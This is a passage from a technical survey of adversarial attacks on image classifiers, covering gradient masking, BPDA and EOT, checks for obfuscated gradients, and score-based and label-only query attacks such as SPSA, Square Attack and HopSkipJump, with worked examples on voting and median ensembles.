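The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. In the simplest case, the layer is a preprocessing step that returns almost the same image, such as JPEG compression, so the attacker can use the identity, g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1.

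BPDA needs a different approximation g for the encoding of Buckman and colleagues. With ten levels, this encoding turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000, and each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the value rises. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with gradual ramps on the backward pass only. An encoded network without adversarial training had 50% accuracy under Buckman and colleagues' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

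Athalye and colleagues found that using g on both passes was often far less effective, and against one defense it did not work at all, probably because the layers after g then receive values they would never receive in the real network. This matters less for ensembles, where only the loss comes after the combination rule. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a mean on both passes, attacked that model, and found that the resulting images fooled the real defense more often than images from a direct attack did.

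For stochastic gradients the repair is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. If r stands for the random choices and f_r for the classifier that results from them, then

∇ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f_rᵢ(x).

Each step of PGD uses this average over n draws. Ten draws per step were enough to cut the accuracy of Dhillon and colleagues' defense to 0% at a budget of 0.031. EOT cut the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defense from 32.8% to 0%, although they had considered an attack over a large number of random choices computationally impossible. Zhang and colleagues needed more draws against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense, but saw no consistent gain beyond 100.

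EOT alone does not help against a vote. The first equality in the formula requires f_r to have a usable derivative, which a vote lacks. If an ensemble adds random noise to the image and then takes a vote, the expected vote changes smoothly with the image, but each run has a gradient of zero, and so does the average over runs. The attacker has to replace the vote with something smooth before averaging over the noise. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA and EOT in this way against the parts of Guo and colleagues' defense that were both random and non-differentiable.

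### Does BPDA apply to a vote?

Devvrit and colleagues argue that BPDA does not apply to a majority vote because it covers only discrete steps that are close to the identity. They are right that the identity does not approximate a vote. With three members and ten classes, a vote takes in 30 logits and returns ten counts, so the input and output differ in size.

But the identity is only a special case of BPDA, which accepts any smooth g that is close to the real step. The encoding of Buckman and colleagues, which turns one number into several, is not close to the identity either. For a vote, a natural choice of g is the sum of the members' softmax probabilities. When the members are confident, each gives a probability close to 1 for its chosen class and close to 0 for the rest, so the sum is close to the vote count. In the earlier example of three members on a line, the mean margin also works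 as g, because following its slope leads to the inputs where the vote is wrong.

Choosing g well is difficult. The attacker can bring the softmax sum closer to the vote by dividing the logits by a smaller and smaller temperature, but the gradient then approaches zero because the vote is flat. A smoother stand-in has a better gradient, but following it may not change the vote. For example, one member can make the sum of the logits wrong while the vote stays right, as in Devvrit and colleagues' ensemble of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues would call such a loss inconsistent, because a higher value does not always mean a stronger attack. Devvrit and colleagues went on to design attacks specifically for votes.

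A poor stand-in can itself mask the gradient. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a model that uses a hard rule on the forward pass and a soft version on the backward pass. The soft version matches the hard rule so poorly that it weakens ordinary gradient attacks. The evaluation therefore includes attacks on soft versions of the model and Square Attack on the real one, and the reported accuracy is the lowest under any attack. A BPDA attack on a vote may likewise fail because of a poor stand-in.

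### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behavior that suggest masking:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks. An iterative attack that loses to a single step has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not succeed on every image. At ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform gray, so with ten equally common classes robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.
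4. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

The second sign, which Square Attack revealed in the model of Xiao and colleagues, is especially informative. The defense of Buckman and colleagues showed it before anyone broke that defense. Accuracy was 80% under the designers' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. But a black-box attack has to be strong to reveal masking. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, cites the failure of transfer attacks as evidence against masking but includes no query attacks.

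People can also misread the signs. Verma and Swami's ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. Its accuracy fell as the budget grew, and they took this as evidence that it was not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues took the same curve as a clear sign of masking, because accuracy should have fallen much further. The network that Gomes trained on one-step attacks shows the fifth sign in an extreme form. Its accuracy rose from 71% on clean images to 77% after a one-step attack at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255.

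Gradient masking by a hard vote should be quick to detect with PGD. PGD never leaves its starting point, so almost any working black-box attack will do better, and removing the limit on perturbation size will not help PGD. Masking by a median is harder to detect because PGD moves the image and fools the ensemble on some images. The fourth sign, that random sampling finds adversarial examples, is unlikely to appear for either rule, since the effects of random changes to thousands of color values mostly cancel out.

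### Passing the checklist is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) refuted this with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add, masks gradients but shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a network with and without it on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and attacked both versions with ten-step PGD.

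| Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| 4/255 | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

*Accuracy in percent, with adversarial training throughout. EOT averages 25 gradients per step.*

The noise seemed to add about five points of robust accuracy at the smaller budget and ten at the larger. But under EOT attacks, the noisy network was less robust than the one without noise at both budgets. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist, but warn that this may still miss some cases. EOT would miss masking by a deterministic vote or median, for instance, because these have no randomness to average over.

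Recent papers still try to rule out gradient obfuscation. *MPD-SGR* (2025) ran five tests on networks whose neurons communicate in pulses and found none. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites three properties of a new defense as evidence against it. Gomes objects that such tests are crude because most give only a yes or no, while masking is a matter of degree. Black-box attacks also need a lot of computation and depend heavily on their settings.

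A more direct check compares the gradient with a measured slope. *DRIFT* (2025), which defends image classifiers with random transformations, measured the loss a distance η to either side of each image in random directions, with η between 0.0001 and 0.01. The slopes agreed closely with the gradient, which the paper takes as a sign that the gradient is informative. But for an ensemble, the result can depend on η. In the three-member example, the median's gradient at the start is +0.5. With η = 0.01 the measured slope is also +0.5, so the median passes even though its gradient leads away from the wrong answer. With η = 0.1 the slope is −0.5, which leads toward the wrong answer. A vote passes at any η below 0.2, because the gradient and the slope are both zero. *DRIFT* also reports the size of the gradient, which would expose the vote's masking but not the median's.

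Another approach is to test the attack on a classifier that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues applied such a test, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, to the defense of Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The evaluator keeps the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, then runs the original attack. A strong enough attack should find an example every time, but the attack from the defense's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

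## Query attacks that estimate a slope from output scores

An attacker whose gradient is zero or misleading can still submit two inputs some distance apart and compare the outputs. This is called zeroth-order optimization because it uses only a function's values, not its derivative. The attacks in this section are score-based, meaning the attacker sees a score for every class rather than only the predicted label. For an ensemble, these scores may be median logits or vote counts.

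### Comparing outputs farther apart

In the earlier example of three members on a line, the attacker starts at x = 0 and gets a wrong answer once x passes 0.6. To measure a slope, the attacker queries the ensemble at −h and h, subtracts the first output from the second and divides by 2h.

| Output | At −0.01 and 0.01 | Slope | At −0.5 and 0.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 0.495, 0.505 | +0.5 | 1.10, 0.10 | −1.0 |
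| CrossMax margin | 0.075, 0.125 | +2.5 | 0.85, 0.10 | −0.75 |
| Votes, right minus wrong | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 1 | −2 |
| Label only | right, right | 0 | right, right | 0 |

With h = 0.01, the measured slopes equal the gradients, so they are just as useless. With h = 0.5, all three slopes are negative, so the attacker moves right, toward the wrong answer. The vote count helps because member A already votes for the wrong answer at x = 0.5, even though the majority is still correct.

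The label alone gives no signal at either distance. It would differ between x = −0.7 and x = 0.7, but only because x = 0.7 is already an adversarial example.

### The gradient of a smoothed function

With thousands of color values, the attacker needs a slope for each of them. Let f(x) be the score that the attacker wants to lower, such as the ensemble's margin. Let u be a vector of d independent random numbers, one for each color value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smoothed function is the average of f over noisy copies of the image:

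f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu)].

This average has a gradient even where f has none. To see why, write y = x + σu for the noisy image. Its probability density is p(y), which is proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²), so

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y) dy.

The image x now appears only in the density, which is smooth. Moving x changes how much weight each y gets, but not the value f(y). The derivative of the density with respect to x is p(y)(y − x)/σ², and therefore

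∇f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) · (y − x)/σ² · p(y) dy = E[f(x + σu) u] / σ.

The right-hand side contains only outputs of f and random numbers that the attacker chose, so f may be flat almost everywhere and may jump, as a vote does. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) bases an attack on this derivation.

In practice the attacker replaces the expectation with an average over a limited number of draws, and this average can be very noisy. In the example, the median margin at the start is 0.5. With σ = 0.1, each draw contributes about 0.5u/0.1 = 5u, which has a standard deviation of 5, while the slope the attacker wants to measure is only −0.72. The remedy is to query in pairs. Since −u is as likely as u, the identity can also be written as

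∇f_σ(x) = E[(f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)) u] / (2σ),

and the constant 0.5 cancels out.

### What the width does

The width σ determines how far apart the compared points are. A larger σ smooths more broadly and makes it easier to leave a local minimum, while a smaller σ keeps more of the function's detail (Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster, 2023, *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*). In the three-member example, the smoothed slopes at the start are as follows.

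| σ | Smoothed median | Smoothed vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| 0.10 | −0.72 | −1.08 |
| 0.20 | −0.95 | −2.46 |

At σ = 0.1, the smoothed median slopes downward over the whole range, so the local minimum that trapped PGD is gone. The smoothed vote has a negative slope at every width in the table, but the attacker could not measure it at the small widths because a vote changes only if a draw passes x = 0.2. That happens about once in 30,000 draws at σ = 0.05 and about once in six at σ = 0.2.

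The width σ can also be too large. If the inputs that fool the ensemble form a much narrower region, they hardly affect the average. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) shows the effects of too small and too large a width in a related setting, a search over a network's weights. A wide search crossed a flat gap that stopped a narrow search and ordinary finite differences. But wide searches also tend toward areas where most nearby points score well, so they are less suitable when the good solutions lie along a narrowing path.

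Smoothing also changes the function the attacker optimizes. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives a bound of σM√d on the difference between f_σ and f when f changes by at most M per unit of distance. A vote jumps at a boundary, so no such M exists, and the smoothed vote near the boundary can be well above or below the real one. The attacker therefore uses f_σ only to choose a direction, and tests each new image on the real ensemble.

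### SPSA and the defenses it broke

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned a 1992 optimization method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) into an attack. It uses random signs in place of normally distributed noise. With f as the margin, it works like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the perturbation budget.
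2. Draw N vectors v₁, …, v_N, in which every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. For each vector, query the classifier at x + δvᵢ and x − δvᵢ, and compute gᵢ = vᵢ · [f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)] / (2δ).
4. Average the N estimates and move the image a step in the opposite direction, to lower the margin.
5. Project the image back into the budget.
6. Repeat until the margin is well below zero or the steps run out.

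Suppose f is close to linear over this distance, with slope sⱼ for color value j. Then entry j of one estimate is sⱼ plus the slopes of all the other color values, each multiplied by a random sign. Averaging the estimates over many vectors leaves approximately sⱼ, because the other terms tend to cancel.

Uesato and colleagues chose their settings for reliability, not to save queries. They set δ = 0.01 and N = 8,192, allowed 100 steps, and used Adam, a rule from network training that adapts the size of each step. At two queries per vector, a full run takes about 1.6 million queries per image, although many attacks succeeded in fewer than ten steps.

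They tested five defenses, but used SPSA as the main attack only where the gradient was missing or impractical to compute.

| Defense | Original type of evaluation | Stronger attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (Guo and colleagues) | 15 | SPSA | 0 |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (Song and colleagues) | 75 | SPSA | 10 |
| Denoising network (Liao and colleagues) | 75 | PGD through the whole defense | 0 |
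| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 36 | Gradient averaged over the random choices | 1 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47 | SPSA | 51 |

*Accuracy in percent. PixelDefend and adversarial training: CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The others: ImageNet at 2/255.*

The first two rows are the evidence for SPSA. JPEG compression has no useful derivative, and the earlier evaluation had used adversarial examples made on the undefended network. SPSA attacked the compression and the network together and reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend runs an optimization on every image before classifying it, so the gradient vanishes as it passes back through the optimization steps. SPSA needs only the final output, and it reduced accuracy to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with an approximate gradient. The comparison is rough because Uesato and colleagues built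 their own version of PixelDefend and could test only 100 images.

Gradient attacks defeated the denoising network and the random resizing. Earlier evaluations of both defenses had also used substitute models, but the gradients of the real defenses turned out to be usable.

As a useful control, SPSA was also run on the adversarially trained network, where it did slightly worse than PGD, as it should when the gradient is informative. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Others have since used SPSA for this kind of check. For example, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) used it in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* to test whether their network's robustness came from obfuscated gradients.

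### One color value at a time, or all at once

SPSA changes every color value in each query. The older approach is to change one at a time. *ZOO* (2017), short for zeroth-order optimization, estimates the slope for color value i as

[f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / (2h),

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The estimate is accurate if f is smooth, but a full gradient takes two queries per color value. That is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network whose input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, it is 536,406 queries for a single step.

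*ZOO* estimates slopes for 128 randomly chosen color values at a time, updates only those values and repeats, instead of computing full gradients. It can also search for a low-resolution perturbation, such as 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarge it to the size of the image. This leaves 3,072 numbers to optimize, though the best enlarged perturbation may not fool the network. The attack can then raise the resolution in stages.

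Its step is h = 0.0001 on the 0–1 scale, about a fortieth of the difference between neighboring values in an image file. This works well on a smooth network but is too small for a masked ensemble, because over such a short distance a vote almost never changes and a median almost always gives the slope of the same single member that PGD would have followed. Gradient masking can therefore hinder even an attack that doesn't use gradients.

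Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted for attacks, apply the smoothing identity directly. The attacker draws normally distributed noise, queries in pairs, averages the results and takes a PGD step along the sign of the estimate. On Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, this attack made the network output a randomly chosen wrong class for 99.2% of 1,000 images. It took a median of 11,550 queries per image, about a fiftieth of the number needed to estimate one full gradient coordinate by coordinate.

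Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on a different network, using 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the network's accuracy after at most 300 attack steps, for different numbers of slope estimates per step.

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Accuracy in percent; ε = 2/255.*

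SPSA and NES perform nearly identically, so it hardly matters whether the noise is drawn from a normal distribution or consists of random signs. ZOO is much weaker with the same number of queries, but Uesato and colleagues ran it without the smaller search space that *ZOO* recommends for large images. The network had no defense, so the comparison measures how efficient the attacks are, not how well they get past gradient masking.

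### How queries grow with dimension

A single random direction carries little information about a gradient with thousands of entries. For a function that is close to linear, the average of N SPSA estimates has a typical cosine with the true gradient of

√(N / (N + d − 1)),

where d is the number of color values. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. With d = 3,072, 100 random directions give a cosine of 0.18. That is a poor estimate, but steps along it still make progress. To get the same cosine with d = 268,203, the attacker needs about 8,700 directions. The cost of an equally good step is thus proportional to the dimension.

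The theory of convex functions, which have no local minima other than the global one, gives the same factor of d. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* collects results showing that gradient descent on a smooth convex function needs on the order of LR²/τ gradients to get within τ of the minimum value. Here L limits how fast the gradient changes, and R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. A method that compares pairs of function values needs on the order of dLR²/τ queries. In general, a better algorithm can't remove the factor of d. Over a wide range of accuracies, any method that uses only exact function values needs at least about d√(LR²/τ) queries, while the best gradient methods need about √(LR²/τ) gradients.

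A network's margin is not convex, so these results don't predict how many queries an attack needs. Attacks often need far fewer than the worst case. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* discusses a similar puzzle in the fine-tuning of language models, where zeroth-order methods work even with about a billion parameters. One hypothesis in the survey is that only a much smaller "effective dimension" matters.

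High dimension causes a second problem for attacks on ensembles. Suppose again that x in the three-member example is the average of changes to 3,072 color values. If SPSA moves each value by δ in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and x typically moves by only δ/√3,072, or 0.018δ. Even with δ = 0.5, x moves by about 0.009, so the attacker is again comparing the median at roughly ±0.01, where its slope points in the wrong direction and the vote never changes. Averaging over more directions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of that misleading slope more precise.

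The attacker can fix this by moving many color values together. If the attacker divides the image into 16 equal areas and gives all values in an area the same sign, x typically moves by 0.125 when δ = 0.5. Comparing the median at −0.125 and 0.125 then gives a slope of −0.7, which leads the attacker to an image the ensemble misclassifies. The shape of the noise can therefore matter as much as its size. Real ensemble members respond to more complicated patterns than an average, however, so the attacker can't know the best grouping in advance.

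### Square: random search without a slope

Square Attack, the fourth part of AutoAttack, does not estimate a slope at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the ℓ∞ version as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each color channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each color channel, add +2ε or −2ε to the whole square, then clip the result to the budget. Every value inside the square is again ε above or below its original, unless the limits of a valid image prevent this.
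3. Query the classifier. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the change. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule. The first ones cover 5% of the image.

Square Attack changes pixels by as much as the budget allows and moves neighboring pixels in the same direction. On an ordinary ImageNet network with a budget of 0.05, it needed 73 queries on average. When Andriushchenko and colleagues gave every value in the square its own random sign, the average rose to 153, and when they also scattered the changed pixels over the image, it rose to 401. Bandits, an attack that estimates the gradient from finite differences, needed 727.

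Square also did much better against gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a handwritten-digit network by Mądry and colleagues that had adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations. Under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, this network masks its gradient. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the attacks left the following accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
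|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 69.2 |
| PGD, 100 starts | 36.0 |
| Bandits, 10,000 queries | 32.4 |
| Square (ℓ2 version), 10,000 queries | 2.4 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Bandits uses no gradients, but it left more than thirteen times as many images correctly classified as Square did. This is direct evidence that masking can also weaken query attacks based on finite differences. On two other digit networks with masked gradients, a single run of Square reduced accuracy to 6.1% and 2.6%, while PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reach similar figures of 4.1% and 5.0%.

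*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) builds on the same stripes and squares. Its QuEry Attack keeps a population of 70 perturbed images, selects those with the lowest margins and combines pairs of them. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with and without transformations that block the gradient, at a budget of 6/255.

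| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 428 |
| JPEG compression | 93.5% | 287 |
| Fewer color levels | 96.0% | 72 |
| Blurring | 99.0% | 6 |

The attacks on defended networks were allowed about twice as many queries as those on the undefended network, which may account for some of the extra successes. Still, none of the transformations made the network harder to attack.

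In the three-member example, Square would try only x = −0.7 and x = 0.7, and x = 0.7 fools both the vote and the median. With a real image, a vote is harder for Square to fool than a median, because Square keeps a change only if the score strictly improves. If a square brings a member closer to switching but does not make it switch, the vote count stays the same and the attack discards the change. A median margin responds to smaller changes, so Square can build up progress over many queries.

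### k-winners-take-all

K-winners-take-all is a defense meant to destroy gradients, and attacks on it show what smoothing can do. In most networks, each layer passes on its positive values and sets negative ones to zero. This defense passes on only the k largest values in a layer (the top 10% in the tested version) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are in the top 10%, so the output jumps. Xiao and colleagues reported that their defense had a CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

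Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with at most 40 in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction. It stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all as the input changed by only 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each plateau but did not reflect the jumps at its edges.

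From this they expected that an attack using finite differences over a larger distance would work. Their final attack used true gradients instead, so it was not a query attack. At each of 100 steps, they made 20,000 noisy copies of the image in pairs, x + r and x − r, where the noise r had a standard deviation of 8/255. They then averaged the gradient of the cross-entropy over all the copies. This is EOT with noise that the attacker adds. It took two million gradient computations per image and reduced accuracy to 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second.

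The result is strong evidence that the defense hid adversarial examples and that averaging gradients over a neighborhood can find them. It is weaker evidence about query attacks, because they estimate the gradient of the average score, which can differ from the average of the gradients. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) explains the difference for robot simulations, in which contact between objects causes jumps. Averaging the true gradients misses the jumps and gives a biased estimate, while an estimate from function values includes them and is unbiased, but often much noisier. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) found that on practical control tasks, reducing the noise often mattered more than dealing with the jumps. This may be why averaged gradients worked well enough against k-winners-take-all.

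For ensembles, the difference depends on the combination rule. A median of the members' logits has kinks but no jumps, so the average of its true gradients equals the gradient of the smoothed median. With σ = 0.1, both are −0.72 at the start of the three-member example. The attack on k-winners-take-all should therefore also work on a median if the noise is wide enough to reach past the misleading region. It cannot work against a vote, and neither can EOT alone, because the smoothed vote's slope of −2.46 at σ = 0.2 comes entirely from the jumps, which the true gradients do not include.

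## Query attacks that use only the predicted label

Many classifiers return only the predicted label, so an attacker has no margins or vote counts. The label changes only at the boundary between two classes, so the attacker learns from it only there. Label-only attacks therefore start across a boundary from the original image, at an image the classifier already gets wrong, and move toward the original while keeping the label wrong.

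### Starting from the wrong side

In the three-member example, suppose the attacker knows that the ensemble is wrong at x = 0.7. It is right at 0, so the label must change somewhere in between. Bisection finds the boundary by repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half whose two ends have different labels. The first four queries are at 0.35, 0.525, 0.6125 and 0.569, and the label is wrong only at 0.6125. After ten queries the remaining interval is 0.0007 wide and contains the boundary at 0.6.

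The vote, the median and CrossMax give the same label at every x in this example, so the ten answers are the same for all three. The flat stretch that stopped PGD on the vote and the rise that stopped it on the median have no effect on bisection. In general, a label-only attack cannot distinguish two ensembles whose labels match on every input, however different their gradients are.

For a real image, the attack usually starts from noise. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* draws every color value at random from 0 to 255 until the network outputs a wrong class. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class starts from a photograph of that class. Both starting points are far outside any reasonable perturbation budget, and bisection along the straight line back to the original usually ends far outside it too. The attacker then has to move along the decision boundary to a point nearer the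 original, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

These attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so one run gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every perturbation budget ε.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the first such attack that worked on large image networks, the Boundary Attack. It is a random walk:

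1. Start at a misclassified image.
2. Draw a random direction and take a small sideways step, chosen so that the distance to the original stays the same.
3. Take a small step toward the original.
4. Query the classifier. If the new image is still misclassified, move there. Otherwise stay put.
5. Repeat until the steps toward the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

The attack sets its own step sizes. At a small enough scale the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. The attack shortens the sideways step if far fewer than half do, and lengthens it if half or more do.

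The Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those from the best gradient attacks of the time, but it needed many more queries. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while a gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack reached a change that people can hardly see after far fewer queries than it needed to converge.

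Gradient masking made little difference to the attack. The paper tested it on two networks with defensive distillation, on which a one-step gradient attack failed completely. On handwritten digits, the median squared size of the perturbation was 0.0042 for the distilled network and 0.0036 for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the squared size was roughly twice as large for the distilled network, so the perturbation itself was about 1.5 times as large. Distillation may have helped slightly there, but far less than the failed gradient attack suggested.

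### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejections as well. Let φ(x) be +1 if the classifier gets x wrong and −1 if it gets x right. At a point x on the boundary, the attack draws B random unit vectors u and computes

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u.

Vectors that lead to the wrong side count as they are, and vectors that lead to the right side count with their sign reversed. All of them then point at least slightly into the wrong region. Their components along the boundary cancel on average, which leaves the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Each round of the attack has three steps:

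1. Bisect between the current misclassified image and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate v there from random label queries, 100 in the first round and more in later ones.
3. Step along v into the wrong region. The first length tried in round t is the current distance to the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the label is wrong.

The third step moves away from the boundary so that the bisection that follows ends closer to the original. Suppose the boundary is a flat plane at distance 1 from the original, and the current point lies on it, 3 units to the side of the nearest point. Its distance from the original is √10, or 3.16. A step of length 1 perpendicular to the plane takes the attacker to height 2. Bisection along the straight line back to the original then finds the boundary 1.5 units to the side, at a distance of 1.80 from the original.

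The estimate works only very close to the boundary. Farther away, all the noisy copies get the same label and v is an average of random vectors. In d dimensions, a random vector of length δ typically moves only δ/√d across the boundary, so the bisection has to be at least that precise. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by d. For a CIFAR-10 image under the ℓ2 norm, the bisection then takes 18 halvings, so the first round uses about 120 queries. Chen and colleagues also subtract the average of φ from each answer, which reduces the noise when most of the copies land on one side.

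HopSkipJump's proof that v points in the correct direction assumes a smooth score whose sign gives the label. A vote has no smooth score, but its boundary is usually smooth. At almost every point on the boundary, only one member is switching classes, so the ensemble's boundary near that point is the same as that member's. In the three-member example, that member is B, whose margin crosses zero at 0.6 with a slope of −1. The vote lacks the slope that PGD needs at the original image, but HopSkipJump measures a direction at the boundary, where the vote changes.

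On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images in 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries for the same success rate.

Chen and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump on three defended digit networks. With a budget of 0.3, it fooled a distilled network on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. The second defense, region-based classification, resembles a voting ensemble, but it uses one network to label many random points around the image and takes a majority vote. HopSkipJump fooled it on 82% of images with 2,000 queries, and with 10,000 to 50,000 it did about as well as BPDA, which uses gradients. Because the points are random, two identical queries near the boundary can return different labels, which disrupts the bisection. Chen and colleagues had to make the bisection coarser,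 and the attack converged somewhat more slowly than usual.

The third network was adversarially trained, and HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries. A gradient attack similar to PGD succeeded on 7.4%. This is a useful control because it shows that HopSkipJump rarely succeeded on the network with strong evidence of robustness, even though it succeeded widely on the network with masked gradients and the one with a vote.

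### The distance along a ray

Another family of attacks turns the label into a number that the attacker can minimize. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, consider rays that leave the original image x₀ in different directions θ. For each ray they define the distance to the nearest wrong answer,

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x₀ + λ θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y },

where f returns the predicted class and y is the correct one. The smallest adversarial perturbation lies along the direction with the smallest g.

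The label jumps from right to wrong as the attacker moves out along a ray, but turning the ray slightly usually shifts the point where it meets the boundary only slightly. If the boundary is a flat plane at distance h, a ray at angle α to the perpendicular meets it at distance h/cos α, which changes smoothly with α. The function g therefore has a useful slope even when the classifier's output is a step function.

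The distance g can still jump where one part of the boundary lies behind another. Suppose the only misclassified inputs nearby form a disc of radius 1 whose center is 3 units away. A ray aimed at the center meets the disc at distance 2. As the ray turns, the distance rises to 2.83 at an angle of 19.5 degrees. Beyond that angle the ray misses the disc, and g jumps to the distance of the next misclassified region, or to infinity if there is none. A slope measured beside such a jump is useless, and an attacker whose rays all miss the disc gets no sign that it exists. Such jumps could be more common for a vote than for one network, because the inputs that fool two of three members at once may form small separate pockets.

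Jumps also affect how the attacker computes g. Bisection between the original and a distant misclassified point finds a place where the label changes, but not necessarily the nearest one. For the first direction, Cheng and colleagues therefore move outward in small steps until the label changes, and bisect only within the last step. Each later direction differs little from the previous one, so they start at the previous distance and adjust it by 1% at a time until the label changes.

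The OPT attack then minimizes g with the same finite differences that other attacks apply to scores. It turns the direction θ slightly in 20 random ways, measures how much g changes each time, and adjusts θ accordingly. This takes many queries because each value of g requires its own bisection, which uses tens of queries.

### One query for each comparison

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) removed most of these bisections. The attacker tests whether a new direction is better than the current one with a single query, at the current distance g(θ) along the new direction, instead of measuring the new direction's exact distance to the boundary. If the label there is wrong, the new ray meets a wrong region at that distance or sooner. If the label is right, the boundary on that ray is normally farther away, although the ray could have passed through a thin wrong region before that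 point.

Sign-OPT runs this check on 200 random changes of direction, then adds together those that shortened the distance and subtracts the rest. It turns the ray toward the result and only then computes g again. The estimate is cruder than OPT's but takes far fewer queries. The table shows the average ℓ2 perturbation for 100 images on an ImageNet network.

| Attack | After 30,000 queries | After 160,000 queries |
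|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 2.99 | 1.21 |

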